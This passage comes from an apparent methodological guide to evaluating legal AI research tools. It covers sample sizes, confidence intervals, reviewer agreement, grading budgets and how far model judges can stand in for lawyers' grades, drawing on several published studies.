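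The overall catch rate also depends on the mix of errors. Suppose reviewers catch 95 percent of invented cases but only 30 percent of omitted exceptions. On a test set with equal numbers of each, they catch 62.5 percent of errors. If four out of five real errors are omitted exceptions and the rest are invented cases, the true catch rate is 43 percent. Organisers should therefore estimate a separate rate for each type of error and weight it by how common that type is in the careful check.

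Researchers also need to decide what counts as an error before they start. In one test for *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, changing the standard raised the share of clinical notes with something to report from 27.8 to 96.5 percent. A legal study has the same problem if a missing statute counts as an error in its test answers but not in its reviewers' guide. Reviewers who follow the guide will then appear to miss errors, and the correction will adjust for mistakes they did not make.

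## How many answers must be reviewed, and by how many people?

Even reviewers who made no mistakes would report a different error rate on a different set of questions. A model that answers 80 percent of all contract questions correctly could easily get 76 percent right on one set of 200 and 84 percent on another. Adding questions reduces this variation but doesn't correct for an unusually strict reviewer, so a study needs enough reviewers as well as enough answers. How many of each it needs depends on the claim being tested. For example, 200 answers can be enough to distinguish a good research tool from a poor one, but not to prove that a tool almost never invents a case.

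### Sizes used in practice

The table lists the sample sizes of several studies and the 95 percent margin of error each would give for a result of 80 percent. The last three rows concern checks of agreement between reviewers.

| Study | Questions, tasks or double-graded answers | Answers, grades or judgments | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues | 202 questions | 808 answers from four systems | ±5.5 points |
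| Vals AI, October 2025 | 200 questions, one later dropped | 995 answers | ±5.6 |
| Ouellette and colleagues | 185 questions | 555 answers | ±5.8 |
| Salinas and colleagues | 40 questions | 2,918 comparisons | ±12.4 |
| Yang and colleagues | 30 tasks | 3,069 scores and comparisons | ±14.3 |
| Curran and colleagues | 216 double-graded answers | 432 labels | ±5.3 |
| Magesh and colleagues | 48 double-graded answers | 96 labels | ±11.3 |
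| *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* | 15 triple-graded answers | 45 grades | ±20.2 |

The margins depend on the second column, not the third. They are also too narrow, because they are calculated as if every item were unrelated to the others. For example, the 15 Thai answers came from only three questions.

Legal tests are often small because expert work is expensive. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), a paper on error bars for language-model tests, gives the example of CUAD, a set of 510 contracts that law students labelled and experienced attorneys checked. Its estimated cost was about $2 million, or almost $4,000 per contract.

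### Estimating one accuracy rate

The margin of error for a rate *p* measured on *n* independent answers is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If researchers repeated the study many times with new questions, about 95 percent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. Solving for *n* gives the number of answers required for a chosen margin *m*:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

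For an accuracy of 80 percent, a margin of error of 5 points requires 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 246 answers. A margin of 3 points requires about 683. Halving the margin quadruples the number of answers required.

The 202 questions in the study by Magesh and colleagues were enough for its main finding. The hallucination rate was 17 percent for Lexis+ AI (interval about 12 to 23 percent) and 33 percent for Westlaw's tool (interval about 27 to 40 percent). The intervals don't overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to the choice of questions.

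Results for subgroups are much less certain. The same study included only 22 questions with false premises, and a rate near 50 percent on 22 questions has a margin of about 20 points. Vals AI found that scores averaged 14 points lower on questions involving more than one jurisdiction, but it tested only 14 of them. If a product's scores varied from question to question with a standard deviation of 30 points, its average on those 14 questions would have a margin of about 17 points.

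#### Small samples

The simple formula fails when a sample is small or nearly all the answers are correct. If a tool answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly, *p* is 1 and the margin is zero, which would mean that the tool is certain never to fail. The Wilson interval avoids this problem:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

For 20 correct answers out of 20, it runs from 84 to 100 percent.

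Bowyer and colleagues tested several methods on simulated data with a known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the simple formula's 95 percent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time, and results were worse for smaller samples. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval both performed well, and either takes only a few lines of code. The simple formula is still convenient for planning, but a legal study has little reason to use it for published results.

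### Rare errors and single error classes

If a fraction *e* of answers contain invented cases, the probability that reviewers find none in *n* answers is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. For 100 answers, this probability is 5 percent when *e* is about 3 percent. Reviewers who find no invented cases in 100 answers can therefore rule out rates above about 3 percent with 95 percent confidence, but not a rate of 2 percent.

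Dividing 3 by the number of clean answers, a method known as the rule of three, gives nearly the same limit. To claim that fewer than 1 percent of answers contain an invented case, reviewers therefore need about 300 answers with none. If they find even one, they need about 470 answers to make the same claim. These numbers also depend on reviewers noticing every invented case. If they catch only 80 percent, they need about 375 answers with none found, instead of 300.

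Researchers who divide errors into classes face a similar problem. If 10 of 200 answers omit an exception, the rate is 5 percent, but the Wilson interval runs from 2.7 to 9.0 percent, so a user could plausibly meet this error as rarely as once in 37 answers or as often as once in 11. A table with ten error classes and a handful of cases in each may help show what can go wrong, but the counts are too small to rank the classes by frequency.

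### Comparing two systems

To compare two tools, researchers should give both the same questions. A hard question then lowers both tools' scores, so part of its effect cancels out. Only questions on which the two tools receive different verdicts affect the comparison.

Suppose that tool A is right 80 percent of the time and tool B 75 percent, and that their verdicts differ on 20 percent of questions. A alone must then be right on 12.5 percent and B alone on 7.5 percent. If *d* is the share of questions with different verdicts and *g* is the gap in accuracy, the number of questions required is approximately

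*n* = 7.85 × (*d* − *g*²) / *g*²

With the constant 7.85, the study has an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual 5 percent level. Here, *n* is 7.85 × (0.20 − 0.0025) / 0.0025, or about 620 questions. If each tool received a separate set of questions, each set would need almost 1,100.

With 200 shared questions and the same share of differing verdicts, a study could reliably detect only gaps of about 9 points or more. Most published legal tests are therefore too small to rank two good tools.

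#### The four-point spread in the Vals study

The figure of 620 questions does not apply directly to the October 2025 study by Vals AI, because its reviewers gave partial credit instead of marking answers right or wrong. For scores, the equivalent formula is

*n* = 7.85 × *s*² / *g*²

where *s* is the standard deviation of the difference between two products' scores on the same question. A gap of 4 points would take about 200 questions if *s* were 20 points, and about 440 if it were 30.

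The published averages are not enough to calculate *s*. The closest figures are the average winning margins, which were 31 points on the 150 questions where the AI products beat the lawyers and 9 points where the lawyers did better. If these were simple averages that together covered every question, the products would lead by about 21 points overall, but their published leads are only 5 to 9 points. Vals AI must have calculated the margins differently, so they can't be used to estimate *s*.

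Even without a value for *s*, there are good reasons not to rank the products. A four-point gap on 199 questions is equivalent to full marks on eight of them. Counsel Stack, which came first, returned nothing on four questions because of technical faults, and perfect answers to those four would have added 2 points to its score. The four-point gap is also the largest of the six gaps between pairs of products. After a standard correction for choosing the largest, it would be statistically significant only if *s* were below about 21 points.

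#### Pairwise comparisons

When reviewers choose the better of two answers, the effect to be measured is the distance between the win rate and 50 percent. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the formula

*n* = 2.63 / (win rate − 0.5)²

for a 90 percent chance of detecting a preference, leaving out ties. A win rate of 56 percent takes about 731 judgments. By the same formula, the 67 percent that Yang and colleagues' lawyers gave the intended document takes about 92, while the 57 percent estimated after balancing length takes about 540.

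Lee recommends collecting 30 to 100 judgments as a pilot and putting the observed win rate into the sample-size formula. This can be misleading, because a pilot that small gives only a rough estimate of the win rate. In Lee's example, a pilot of 50 judgments gives a win rate of 56 percent, with an interval of about 42 to 69 percent. About 73 judgments would be enough if the true rate were 69 percent, but no number would be enough if it were 50 percent. Researchers would do better to decide in advance the smallest preference that would matter to a buyer, and use that in the formula.

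Lee also warns against treating an inconclusive result as proof that two systems are equal. A study with 100 judgments would usually miss a 56 percent preference. To claim that two systems are equally good, researchers need an interval narrow enough to exclude any difference that matters.

### Why related answers count for less

All these formulas assume that answers are independent. Asking for the time limit to sue on a written contract in each of the 50 US states would break this assumption, because a model that omits the rule for sales of goods in one answer will probably omit it in most of them. The 50 answers would then be closer to one answer repeated than to 50 independent ones.

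The design effect measures the loss. If each question produces *b* answers, and the grades of two answers to the same question have a correlation of ρ, then

design effect = 1 + (*b* − 1) × ρ  
effective sample size = number of answers / design effect

Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had two practising lawyers grade 280 answers to case questions from *LegalScope*, a test based on legal examinations and Chinese court judgments. The answers came from 28 models given the same 10 prompts. If, for illustration, grades for answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.2, the design effect would be 1 + 27 × 0.2 = 6.4, and the 280 answers would provide about as much information as 44 independent ones. The equivalent number would be about 119 with a correlation of 0.05 and about 19 with a correlation of 0.5.

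Adding models can't solve this problem, because the effective sample size can't exceed the number of prompts divided by ρ, which is 50 in this example. At the same correlation, the 2,918 comparisons of answers to 40 questions from contracts professors would have an effective sample size of at most 200.

The design effect applies to an average over all the answers, such as how well models in general choose legal authorities. It applies differently to a comparison of two models on the same prompts, because the prompts' difficulty affects both models and cancels out. Such a comparison would still be weak, because each of the 28 models answered only 10 of the prompts that the lawyers graded.

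#### Resampling by question

Researchers who have the individual grades don't have to guess ρ. They can draw 10 prompts at random from the original 10, allowing repeats, keep all 28 answers to each prompt drawn, and recalculate the result. They repeat this several thousand times, and the middle 95 percent of the results forms the 95 percent confidence interval. Drawing single answers instead would make the interval too narrow, because it would treat 28 answers to one prompt as 28 independent pieces of evidence.

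The choice matters in Han and colleagues' study. On a scale from 0 to 100, the lawyers scored the relevance of the models' citations an average of 5.13 points lower than the validity of the models' arguments. When Han and colleagues resampled by prompt, the interval for this difference included zero, so they do not claim the difference is statistically significant. They list the small number of prompts as a limitation.

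Even this interval may be too narrow. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, resampling and the usual correction for clustered questions both performed poorly with small samples. Only the intervals from a Bayesian model that included the clusters contained the true rate as often as they should have. With 10 prompts, the best remedy is to write more.

Similar reasoning applies to source checking. An answer may contain dozens of citations, and a reviewer could check all of them in a few answers or one or two in each of many answers. The organisers of a 2024 competition for systems that answer questions with citations chose the second approach, according to *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025). Systems could cite up to 20 passages per sentence, but judges checked only the first, which left time to cover more topics. This works for estimating how often citations support their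 sentences, but not for a study that calls an answer misgrounded if any of its citations is bad, because reviewers would miss faults in the rest. A legal study could choose citations at random instead of always checking the first, in case the first is usually the best.

### Uncertainty in agreement

A kappa is also an estimate from a sample. Its standard error is approximately

standard error = √(pₒ(1 − pₒ)/*n*) / (1 − pₑ)

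where pₒ and pₑ are again the observed and chance agreement. Magesh and colleagues reported agreement of 85.4 percent and a kappa of 0.77 on 48 answers, which implies that pₑ is about 0.37. The standard error is therefore about 0.08, and the 95 percent interval runs from 0.61 to 0.93. On Landis and Koch's scale, that covers everything from the bottom of "substantial" to well into "almost perfect". Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take about 120 double-graded answers.

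Skewed grades require a larger sample. In both hypothetical batches, lawyers agreed on 80 answers out of 100. For a margin of 0.1, the even batch would need about 250 answers, while the skewed batch, where most answers passed, would need at least 500 because it has fewer failed answers on which to test the lawyers.

Some studies have more than one person grade a fixed share of their answers. In a pilot for *PLawBench* (2026), a test of practical legal work, three legal experts graded responses to at least 10 percent of the questions in each area of law. But a fixed percentage doesn't guarantee a precise estimate of agreement. Ten percent of 200 answers is 20, and with agreement like that in Magesh and colleagues' check, the margin of error for kappa would be about 0.24.

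The Thai examiners' alpha of 0.36 has an interval from −0.09 to 0.71, so the 15 answers are compatible with anything from no agreement beyond chance to fairly good agreement. Akarajaradwong and colleagues calculated the interval by resampling the answers but kept the same three examiners, so it doesn't measure how much alpha would vary with a different panel. The choice of examiners mattered at least as much as the choice of answers, since alpha rises to 0.76 without examiner A and falls to 0.22 without examiner B.

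### More answers or more reviewers?

Generalizability theory, a method used in educational testing, splits the variation in grades into parts with different causes. The Thai study published all 45 grades, so the same can be done for its examiners. On the scale from 0 to 10, the variances are roughly as follows:

| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Real differences between answers | 2.0 |
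| Examiners' general severity | 0.76 |
| Everything else, such as examiners who disagree about one particular answer | 2.2 |

An estimate of severity based on three people is very rough, and much of this one comes from examiner A's low grades on the three disputed answers. The figures still illustrate how the parts behave.

If one examiner grades *n* answers, the variance of the average grade is

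(2.0 + 2.2)/*n* + 0.76

The first term shrinks as the number of answers grows, but the second stays the same. If *k* examiners share the answers equally, with one grade per answer, the second term becomes 0.76/*k*. If all of them grade every answer, the variance is 2.0/*n* + 0.76/*k* + 2.2/(*nk*). The standard error is the square root of the variance:

| Plan | Total grades | Standard error of the average, in points |
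|---|---|---|
| One examiner grades 15 answers | 15 | 1.02 |
| One examiner grades 200 answers | 200 | 0.88 |
| One examiner grades 1,000 answers | 1,000 | 0.87 |
| Three examiners each grade the same 200 answers | 600 | 0.52 |
| Ten examiners each grade 20 different answers | 200 | 0.31 |

When one person grades every answer, increasing the sample from 200 answers to 1,000 barely reduces the error. Dividing the original 200 among ten people cuts the error by almost two-thirds with no additional grading. A study that can collect only one grade per answer should therefore still use many reviewers.

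#### When severity cancels out

A strict reviewer distorts accuracy rates more than comparisons. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on applying generalizability theory to ratings by language models, distinguishes relative error, which changes the order of the items graded, from absolute error, which also includes shifts that raise or lower every score.

A reviewer who grades both tools and takes a point off every answer therefore doesn't change the gap between them. The gap does change if the reviewer's strictness affects one tool more than the other. For example, a reviewer like examiner A would lower the scores of a tool that leaves out section numbers but barely change those of a tool that always includes them. Having several reviewers grade each tool reduces this problem too.

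Researchers must also decide whether their results should apply beyond the reviewers they used. The tutorial advises treating models used as raters as a random sample if the results should apply to competent models in general, and as fixed if only those particular models matter. The same choice applies to human reviewers. A law firm that wants to know whether its own three partners would accept a tool's answers can ignore how other lawyers would grade them. A published accuracy rate usually has to hold for other competent lawyers, so its margin of error should include the variation between reviewers.

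#### Ignoring repeated reviewers

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured what happens when an analysis ignores that the same people grade many items. They used ratings that large groups of people gave to offensive or unsafe text, and simulated comparisons between two models, one deliberately made worse.

In one dataset, the same raters labelled all 20 comments in a batch. When the simulation treated each comment's raters as unrelated, 500 ratings were enough to detect the worse model by its accuracy. When it kept the batches together, 2,500 ratings were needed. For most of the other measures, the number of ratings needed rose two- or fivefold. The exact factors may not apply to lawyers, but a legal study in which four people grade 800 answers has the same structure. Such a study should record who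 graded each answer and include reviewers in the analysis.

#### When to pay for a second grade

A second grade reduces the random part of the variation in an answer's score, while a new question reduces the effect of both that part and the differences between answers. New questions are therefore better unless they cost much more than grades. If V is the variance between answers and E is the remaining variance, giving every answer a second grade is the better use of a fixed budget when

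cost of a new question / cost of a grade > 2V/E

With the Thai figures, 2V/E is about 1.8, so a second grade is worthwhile if writing a question takes more than about twice as long as grading an answer. The threshold is higher when reviewers agree more. Kappa is roughly the share of variation that reflects real differences between answers, so the threshold is roughly 2κ/(1 − κ). At a kappa of 0.77, writing a question would have to take more than about 6.7 times as long as grading an answer.

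Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, reached a stronger conclusion about comparisons. They studied how to tell which of two programs sorts items into two categories more accurately when the people labeling the items are sometimes wrong. They proved that, with a large enough budget, the best way is to collect one label each for as many items as possible. They also searched nearly five billion combinations of settings and found no exception for smaller budgets.

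Taking a majority vote of three people on each item improves the test less than spending the same budget on more items. If each person is right 80 percent of the time, a majority of three is right 89.6 percent of the time, which makes the average measured gap between the programs 1.32 times as large. Reviewing three times as many items once each improves the test by a factor of √3, or 1.73.

The result has exceptions that matter in law. It can fail when new items are expensive, and an expert can take an hour or more to write a legal question with a reference answer. It can also fail when reviewers' errors systematically favour the worse program, for example because they miss mistakes in fluent prose. The proof also covers only labels that apply to both programs at once, whereas legal reviewers have to grade each tool's answer separately. Preferring more questions is probably still good advice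 for settled law, but the proof doesn't establish that.

The best balance between items and raters depends on whether researchers want to know the majority's verdict or the range of opinion. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, summarise simulations from *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) that varied the numbers of items and raters. More items were generally better for checking whether a model matched the majority's verdict, while capturing the range of opinion often took more than ten raters per item. About 1,000 ratings could be enough for either purpose if researchers chose a suitable balance of items and raters.

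These simulations used judgments about toxic comments and similar material, where no statute determines the answer. The equivalent in law is an unsettled legal question, such as whether custom software counts as goods. A study of unsettled questions might ask 15 lawyers each about the same 20 questions, while a study of settled law would do better to divide 300 questions among the 15 lawyers.

The best division can also depend on how researchers combine the grades. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) used a pilot to plan a study in which online workers judged descriptions of a neural network's parts. Two raters per item gave the smallest expected error for most budgets under one method of combining ratings, but one rater was best under another. The researchers chose two raters per item and 90 items per description. Legal researchers could likewise use a pilot to calculate V and E from a few dozen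 double-graded answers before deciding how to spend the rest of their money.

### A worked review plan

Suppose a group of law libraries wants to compare two research tools on settled questions of US law. It expects each tool to answer about 80 percent of the questions correctly and wants to publish both accuracy rates, the difference between them and the reviewers' agreement.

The libraries write 250 questions, each on a different point of law, and put them all to both tools, which gives 500 answers. Ten lawyers each take 25 questions and grade both tools' answers without knowing which tool wrote which. A second lawyer separately grades both answers to 75 randomly chosen questions, for 150 second grades. Because these answers come in pairs, at a correlation of 0.2 within pairs they give about as much information as 125 independent answers, enough to estimate a kappa near 0.77 to within about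 0.1. The organisers rotate the second graders so that each lawyer overlaps with several others, which makes an unusually strict grader easier to identify.

The times and the $150 hourly rate in the budget are assumptions. The plan allows 15 minutes for a rubric score because the median in Yang and colleagues' study, under five minutes, would leave little time to check sources.

| Work | Quantity | Time for each | Hours |
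|---|---|---|---|
| Write questions and reference answers, and have a second lawyer check them | 250 | 90 minutes | 375 |
| Train the reviewers and run a pilot on old examination questions | 10 reviewers | 4 hours | 40 |
| First grades | 500 | 15 minutes | 125 |
| Second grades | 150 | 15 minutes | 37.5 |
| Adjudicate disagreements | About 25 | 30 minutes | 12.5 |
| Total | | | 590 |

At $150 an hour, the total is $88,500, almost two-thirds of it for the questions. A question takes 90 minutes to write, three times as long as the 30 minutes needed for a second pair of grades. That ratio is below the threshold of 6.7 for a kappa of 0.77, so the libraries should double-grade only enough answers to measure agreement and spend the rest of the budget on new questions.

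If all reviewers graded identically, each accuracy rate would have a margin of error of 5 points. Suppose instead that lawyers grading the same answers would report accuracy rates with a standard deviation of 5 points. For the same number of answers, the margin would then be 5.8 points with ten lawyers, 8.5 with two, and 11 with one. If these lawyers had worked together for years, their standards might be more alike than those of lawyers elsewhere, and the margin would be too small for a claim about lawyers in general.

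If the tools' verdicts differ on 20 percent of questions, the study has an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of about 8 points. A gap of 3 points would be too small for the libraries to name a winner. If reviewers find no invented cases in one tool's 250 answers, the libraries can report that fewer than about 1.2 percent of its answers contain one, assuming that the reviewers would have noticed any. To correct the accuracy rates for reviewers' mistakes, the libraries would also have to add hidden test answers, and grading 200 of those would take another 50 hours.

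With half the money, the libraries could keep the ten reviewers and the 150 second grades but would have to cut the questions to about 100. The margin of error for each accuracy rate would rise to about 8 points, and the smallest gap they could reliably detect to 12 points. They could recover some of the lost precision by sharing questions with other libraries, because checking a reference answer that is still current costs much less than writing one.

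## Can model judges extend a small amount of expert review?

Grading the 500 answers in the law libraries' plan takes about 160 hours, including the second grades. Testing eight more tools on the same 250 questions would add 2,000 answers, which would take another 500 hours to grade at 15 minutes each. A model judge could grade them much faster and more cheaply, but the libraries would need to know how closely its grades match a lawyer's.

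To find out, the libraries can have lawyers grade a random sample of each tool's answers while the judge grades every answer. The lawyers and the judge should use the same rubric and reference answers, and the lawyers should not see the judge's grades. Their grades on the sample will show how often they differ and whether the judge grades higher or lower than the lawyers. If the libraries use some of the lawyers' grades to improve the judge's instructions, they should test the final version on grades they didn't use, because it will probably agree more closely with the ones used for tuning.

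### Exam answers and real cases

Han and colleagues ran this check on two kinds of legal work with the same judge, GPT-5.5, and got very different results. Their test, *LegalScope*, has 861 exam questions from the United States, China, the United Kingdom and Australia, each with a reference answer, and 276 prompts based on 56 Chinese court judgments. Each of these prompts gives the facts and asks the model to argue for or against the court's decision on one issue, without adding facts.

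The judge gave each score on a scale from 0 to 4. It graded exam answers against the reference answer and scored case answers separately on three criteria: whether the cited law addresses the issue (citation relevance), whether the answer keeps to the given facts, its assigned side and the other instructions (constraint extraction), and whether the conclusion follows (argument validity). For all 28 models, independent reviewers then graded answers to 80 of the exam questions, and two practising Chinese lawyers graded answers to ten of the case prompts. The averages below are on a scale from 0 to 100, and the human averages come from the published scores for each model.

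| | Exam answers | Case answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with both kinds of grade | 2,240 | 280 |
| Judge's average score | 71.2 | 71.7 |
| Human average score | 67.3 | 73.9 |
| Correlation between single grades | 0.910 | 0.312 |
| Correlation between the models' average scores | 0.948 | 0.703 |
| Correlation between the models' ranks | 0.963 | 0.459 |

On exam answers, the model judge's grades correlated with the reviewers' but were about 4 points higher on average. On case answers, its average grade was about 2 points from the lawyers', but its individual grades correlated little with theirs. A study therefore has to report both the correlation and the difference in averages, because either can look good when the other is bad.

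The reference answers probably explain much of the contrast because they leave the judge little to decide. For the cases, the judge could identify which authority supported the court's position, but it still had to assess how relevant a different authority was and how coherent the argument was.

The lawyers also disagreed with each other, with weighted kappas of 0.676 for citation relevance, 0.560 for constraint extraction and 0.559 for argument validity. The judge's grades varied too. When it graded 200 answers five times, the weighted kappas between its runs ranged from 0.76 to 0.87. But these inconsistencies are too small to explain a correlation of 0.312. If kappa is treated as a rough measure of reliability, the average of two lawyers' grades has a reliability of about 0.75 and the judge's grades about 0.81. A judge that applied the lawyers' standard would then reach a correlation of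 about √(0.75 × 0.81), or 0.78.

Han and colleagues also changed the rubric for constraint extraction and had the judge rescore the answers, but kept the lawyers' original scores. This may have lowered the correlation somewhat, since the wording of a rubric can change a judge's scores. One lawyer gave a set of 200 answers an average score of 75.5. The judge's average for the same answers was 76.8 with an early checklist, 56.3 with a stricter rubric and 71.3 with the final one.

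The notes on the case scores revealed five common types of failure:

| Failure | What the answer does | Scores it mainly lowers |
|---|---|---|
| Citation mismatch | Cites law that is irrelevant, outdated or too broad for the point | Citation relevance |
| Condition omission | Leaves out a condition such as fault, causation or the burden of proof | Constraint extraction |
| Fact extrapolation | Adds evidence or expert opinions that the prompt does not contain | Constraint extraction, argument validity |
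| Stance drift | Argues for the wrong side or changes sides | Constraint extraction, argument validity |
| Conclusion jump | Goes from a general rule to a result without applying the rule to the facts | Argument validity |

In one case, Qwen3 235B had to defend a court's refusal to grant a patient a second expert appraisal of their medical treatment. It cited suitable law and argued reasonably well, but claimed that the first appraisers had examined all the emergency records, which the prompt did not mention. The model judge gave it 4 for citation relevance, 3 for argument validity and 1 for constraint extraction. To catch such additions, a grader has to compare every factual claim with the prompt. The model judge was also least consistent on constraint extraction, giving the same score in all five runs to only 45 percent of answers.

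### Why averages agree better than single grades

A judge that is too harsh on one answer and too generous on the next can still give a model the right average. Suppose that the judge's and the lawyers' scores are equally noisy, that their errors are unrelated, and that they agree on single answers only because some models are better than others. Averaging ten answers per model would then raise a correlation of 0.312 to

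10 × 0.312 / (1 + 9 × 0.312) = 0.82

The actual figure of 0.703 is lower, perhaps because some of the judge's errors consistently favoured or penalised particular models. On the same ten prompts, the judge gave GPT-5.4 Mini 91.7 and Gemini 3 Flash 70.8, while the lawyers gave them 76.7 and 82.5. The judge therefore put GPT-5.4 Mini about 21 points ahead, while the lawyers put it about 6 points behind. Scoring more answers would not remove such a bias. GPT-5.4 Mini comes from the same developer as the judge, and Han and colleagues could not rule out that the judge favoured a familiar style. With only ten prompts, however, chance could also produce large gaps.

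The judge reproduced the lawyers' ranking of the models less well than the correlation of 0.703 implies. That figure depends on the size of the differences between models, so one very weak model can raise it considerably. The lawyers gave Llama 3.1 8B an average of 40.8, at least 18 points below every other model, and a judge needs little legal skill to detect a gap that large. The rank correlation, which ignores the size of the gaps, was only 0.459. On this evidence, the judge could help screen out very poor models but could not choose between two good ones.

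### Models as graders of law students

Several models have done well at grading law students' exams when they had detailed marking instructions. Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026), in *GradeLegal*, had 27 models grade German students' work on the 0-to-18 scale. The students had written 71 solutions to a take-home case in criminal law and 16 solutions to a five-hour mock exam in public law. Every model graded each solution three times under each of four sets of instructions. The table gives the average weighted kappa with the human grades for the best model, GPT-5, and for its successor:

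| Information given to the judge | GPT-5, public law | GPT-5, criminal law | GPT-5.1, public law | GPT-5.1, criminal law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal instructions | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Full instructions and rubric | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Full instructions and sample solution | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Full instructions, rubric and sample solution | 0.911 | 0.599 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

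The rubric helped GPT-5 more than the sample solution did, but GPT-5.1 got worse with the same help. A team that switches to a newer judge should therefore check the new one, even if the old one worked well.

The public-law figure of 0.911 equals the average agreement between the instructor and human assistants who used the rubric. But it comes from only 16 solutions and is the best result from 108 combinations of model and instructions, so some of it is probably luck. Even with this high agreement, GPT-5's grade was too high about 60 percent of the time, too low about 10 percent, and off by two or more points in a third of cases. Weighted kappa can remain high despite such errors because the solutions' grades ranged widely, from 1 to 15 points.

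In criminal law, GPT-5 was off by two or more points 58 percent of the time. The solutions were more than four times as long as those in public law, and a legal expert wrote the rubric after the fact. The study reports no figure for agreement between people on these solutions, so it is unclear whether 0.599 is poor by human standards. Al Zubaer and colleagues recommend such graders for practice feedback, but not for grades that count unless further tests support that use.

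Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Machines*, found similarly high agreement on final exams from leading US law schools. The exams covered civil procedure, contracts, torts and corporations. Al Zubaer and colleagues report that the study used GPT-5 on 205 submissions, and that its grades had correlations with the professors' of up to 0.93 with a detailed rubric and up to 0.80 without explicit guidance. These are the best results, not averages. Even so, agreement sometimes approached that of a professor regrading the same exams later, according to University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?*

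Students wrote all these exam answers, so the results may not carry over to answers by models. *LegalScope* provides some evidence that they do, because its judge graded models' exam answers about as well. The type of task seems to matter more than whether a student or a model wrote the answer.

### Correcting the judge's average

Researchers can use a biased judge if they measure the bias on the experts' sample and add it back:

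corrected average = judge's average over all answers + average of (expert grade − judge grade) on the sample

The expert-reviewed sample corrects the model judge's bias, and the large number of model-judged answers reduces the random error. Survey statisticians call this method a difference estimator, and machine-learning researchers call it prediction-powered inference.

*Beyond Case Law* gives enough detail to work through an example. The study tested models on questions that people had sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency about fire-safety law. GPT-4o judged its own answers against the agency's official ones, and human raters graded GPT-4o's answers too:

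| | Human raters: correct | Human raters: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The human raters accepted 72.0 percent of the answers and the judge accepted 62.1 percent. Their verdicts differed on 11.7 percent of them, nearly always because the judge was stricter. It often rejected answers that gave more detail than a short official answer.

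Suppose the judge grades 2,000 answers and accepts 62.1 percent. People grade a random 100 of those answers, and their verdicts differ from the judge's as in the table. The people's acceptance rate is 9.9 points higher than the judge's on the same answers, so the corrected rate for all 2,000 is 62.1 + 9.9 = 72.0 percent.

The 100 human grades alone would give the same rate but with more random error. If correct answers count as 1 and incorrect ones as 0, the variance of a human grade is 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.202. The difference between the two verdicts is zero for most answers, so its variance is only 0.117 − 0.099² = 0.107. The judge's grades have a variance of 0.621 × 0.379 = 0.235. The variance of the corrected rate is therefore approximately

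0.107/100 + 0.235/2,000 = 0.00119

compared with 0.202/100 = 0.00202 for the human grades alone. The ratio is 1.7, so the 100 human grades are worth about 170. The margin of error falls from 8.8 points to 6.8. The judge's uncorrected rate would have a margin of only 2.1 points but would be almost 10 points too low.

Having the model judge grade more answers adds little, because even an unlimited number would make the 100 expert grades only as informative as about 190 expert grades alone. Researchers gain more by multiplying each of the judge's grades by a weight before applying the formula. The best weight here, about 0.7, makes the 100 expert grades as informative as about 220.

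#### When the correction pays

The human raters in this example were two of the study's authors, who were not lawyers and graded answers against the official ones. The corrected rate therefore estimates how often they would have judged an answer to match the official one. The correction adjusts the judge's average to match the human grades, so it cannot remove mistakes in those grades, even when lawyers do the grading.

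The saving also depends on already having suitable questions. Seventy extra grades would take a lawyer about 17 hours at 15 minutes each, but writing 2,000 new questions with reference answers would take 3,000 hours at 90 minutes each. The method therefore suits a large bank of questions that already have official answers. Testing many tools on the same few questions would help less, because answers to the same question are related.

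A judge must also agree with the experts fairly closely. If *r* is the correlation between their single grades, then with the best weight and unlimited judged answers, *n* expert grades are worth at most

*n* / (1 − *r*²)

With the correlation of 0.910 that Han and colleagues found for exam answers, 100 expert grades combined with the judge's scores could give an estimate as precise as about 580 expert grades alone. With the 0.312 they found for cases, the equivalent would be only about 111 grades. If the judge's scores for cases were used without a weight and varied as much as the lawyers', the equivalent would fall to about 73, so the researchers would do better to ignore the judge.

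Finally, each tool needs its own sample. A single correction for all 28 models in *LegalScope* would add about 2 points to every score, so GPT-5.4 Mini would stay 21 points ahead of Gemini 3 Flash. Each kind of work also needs its own check, including documents that only a model has graded, such as the documents with mixed qualities that Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare.

### Whose reading does the judge follow?

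Salinas and colleagues used a model judge to extend the contracts professors' comparisons to newer models. To test the judge, Meta's Llama-4 Maverick, they used 754 pairs of answers that the professors had compared. For each professor, they removed their vote, found the majority choice among the others, and counted how often the professor and the judge each matched it. They left out about 14 percent of pairs because the remaining votes were tied or nobody else had voted.

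The judge matched the majority more often than most professors did, and as often as the best-matching professor. Salinas and colleagues then had it decide 42,652 comparisons. Claude Opus 4.7 came first, and every model ranked above the professors. The researchers are more confident in this broad pattern than in the order of closely ranked models.

That caution is justified. The professors preferred a model's answer to a colleague's about three-quarters of the time, so a judge that always chose the model's answer would probably match the majority on most of those pairs, but it couldn't rank models against each other. The professors directly compared only two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM. The judge's agreement with the professors on those pairs alone would have been a more relevant test.

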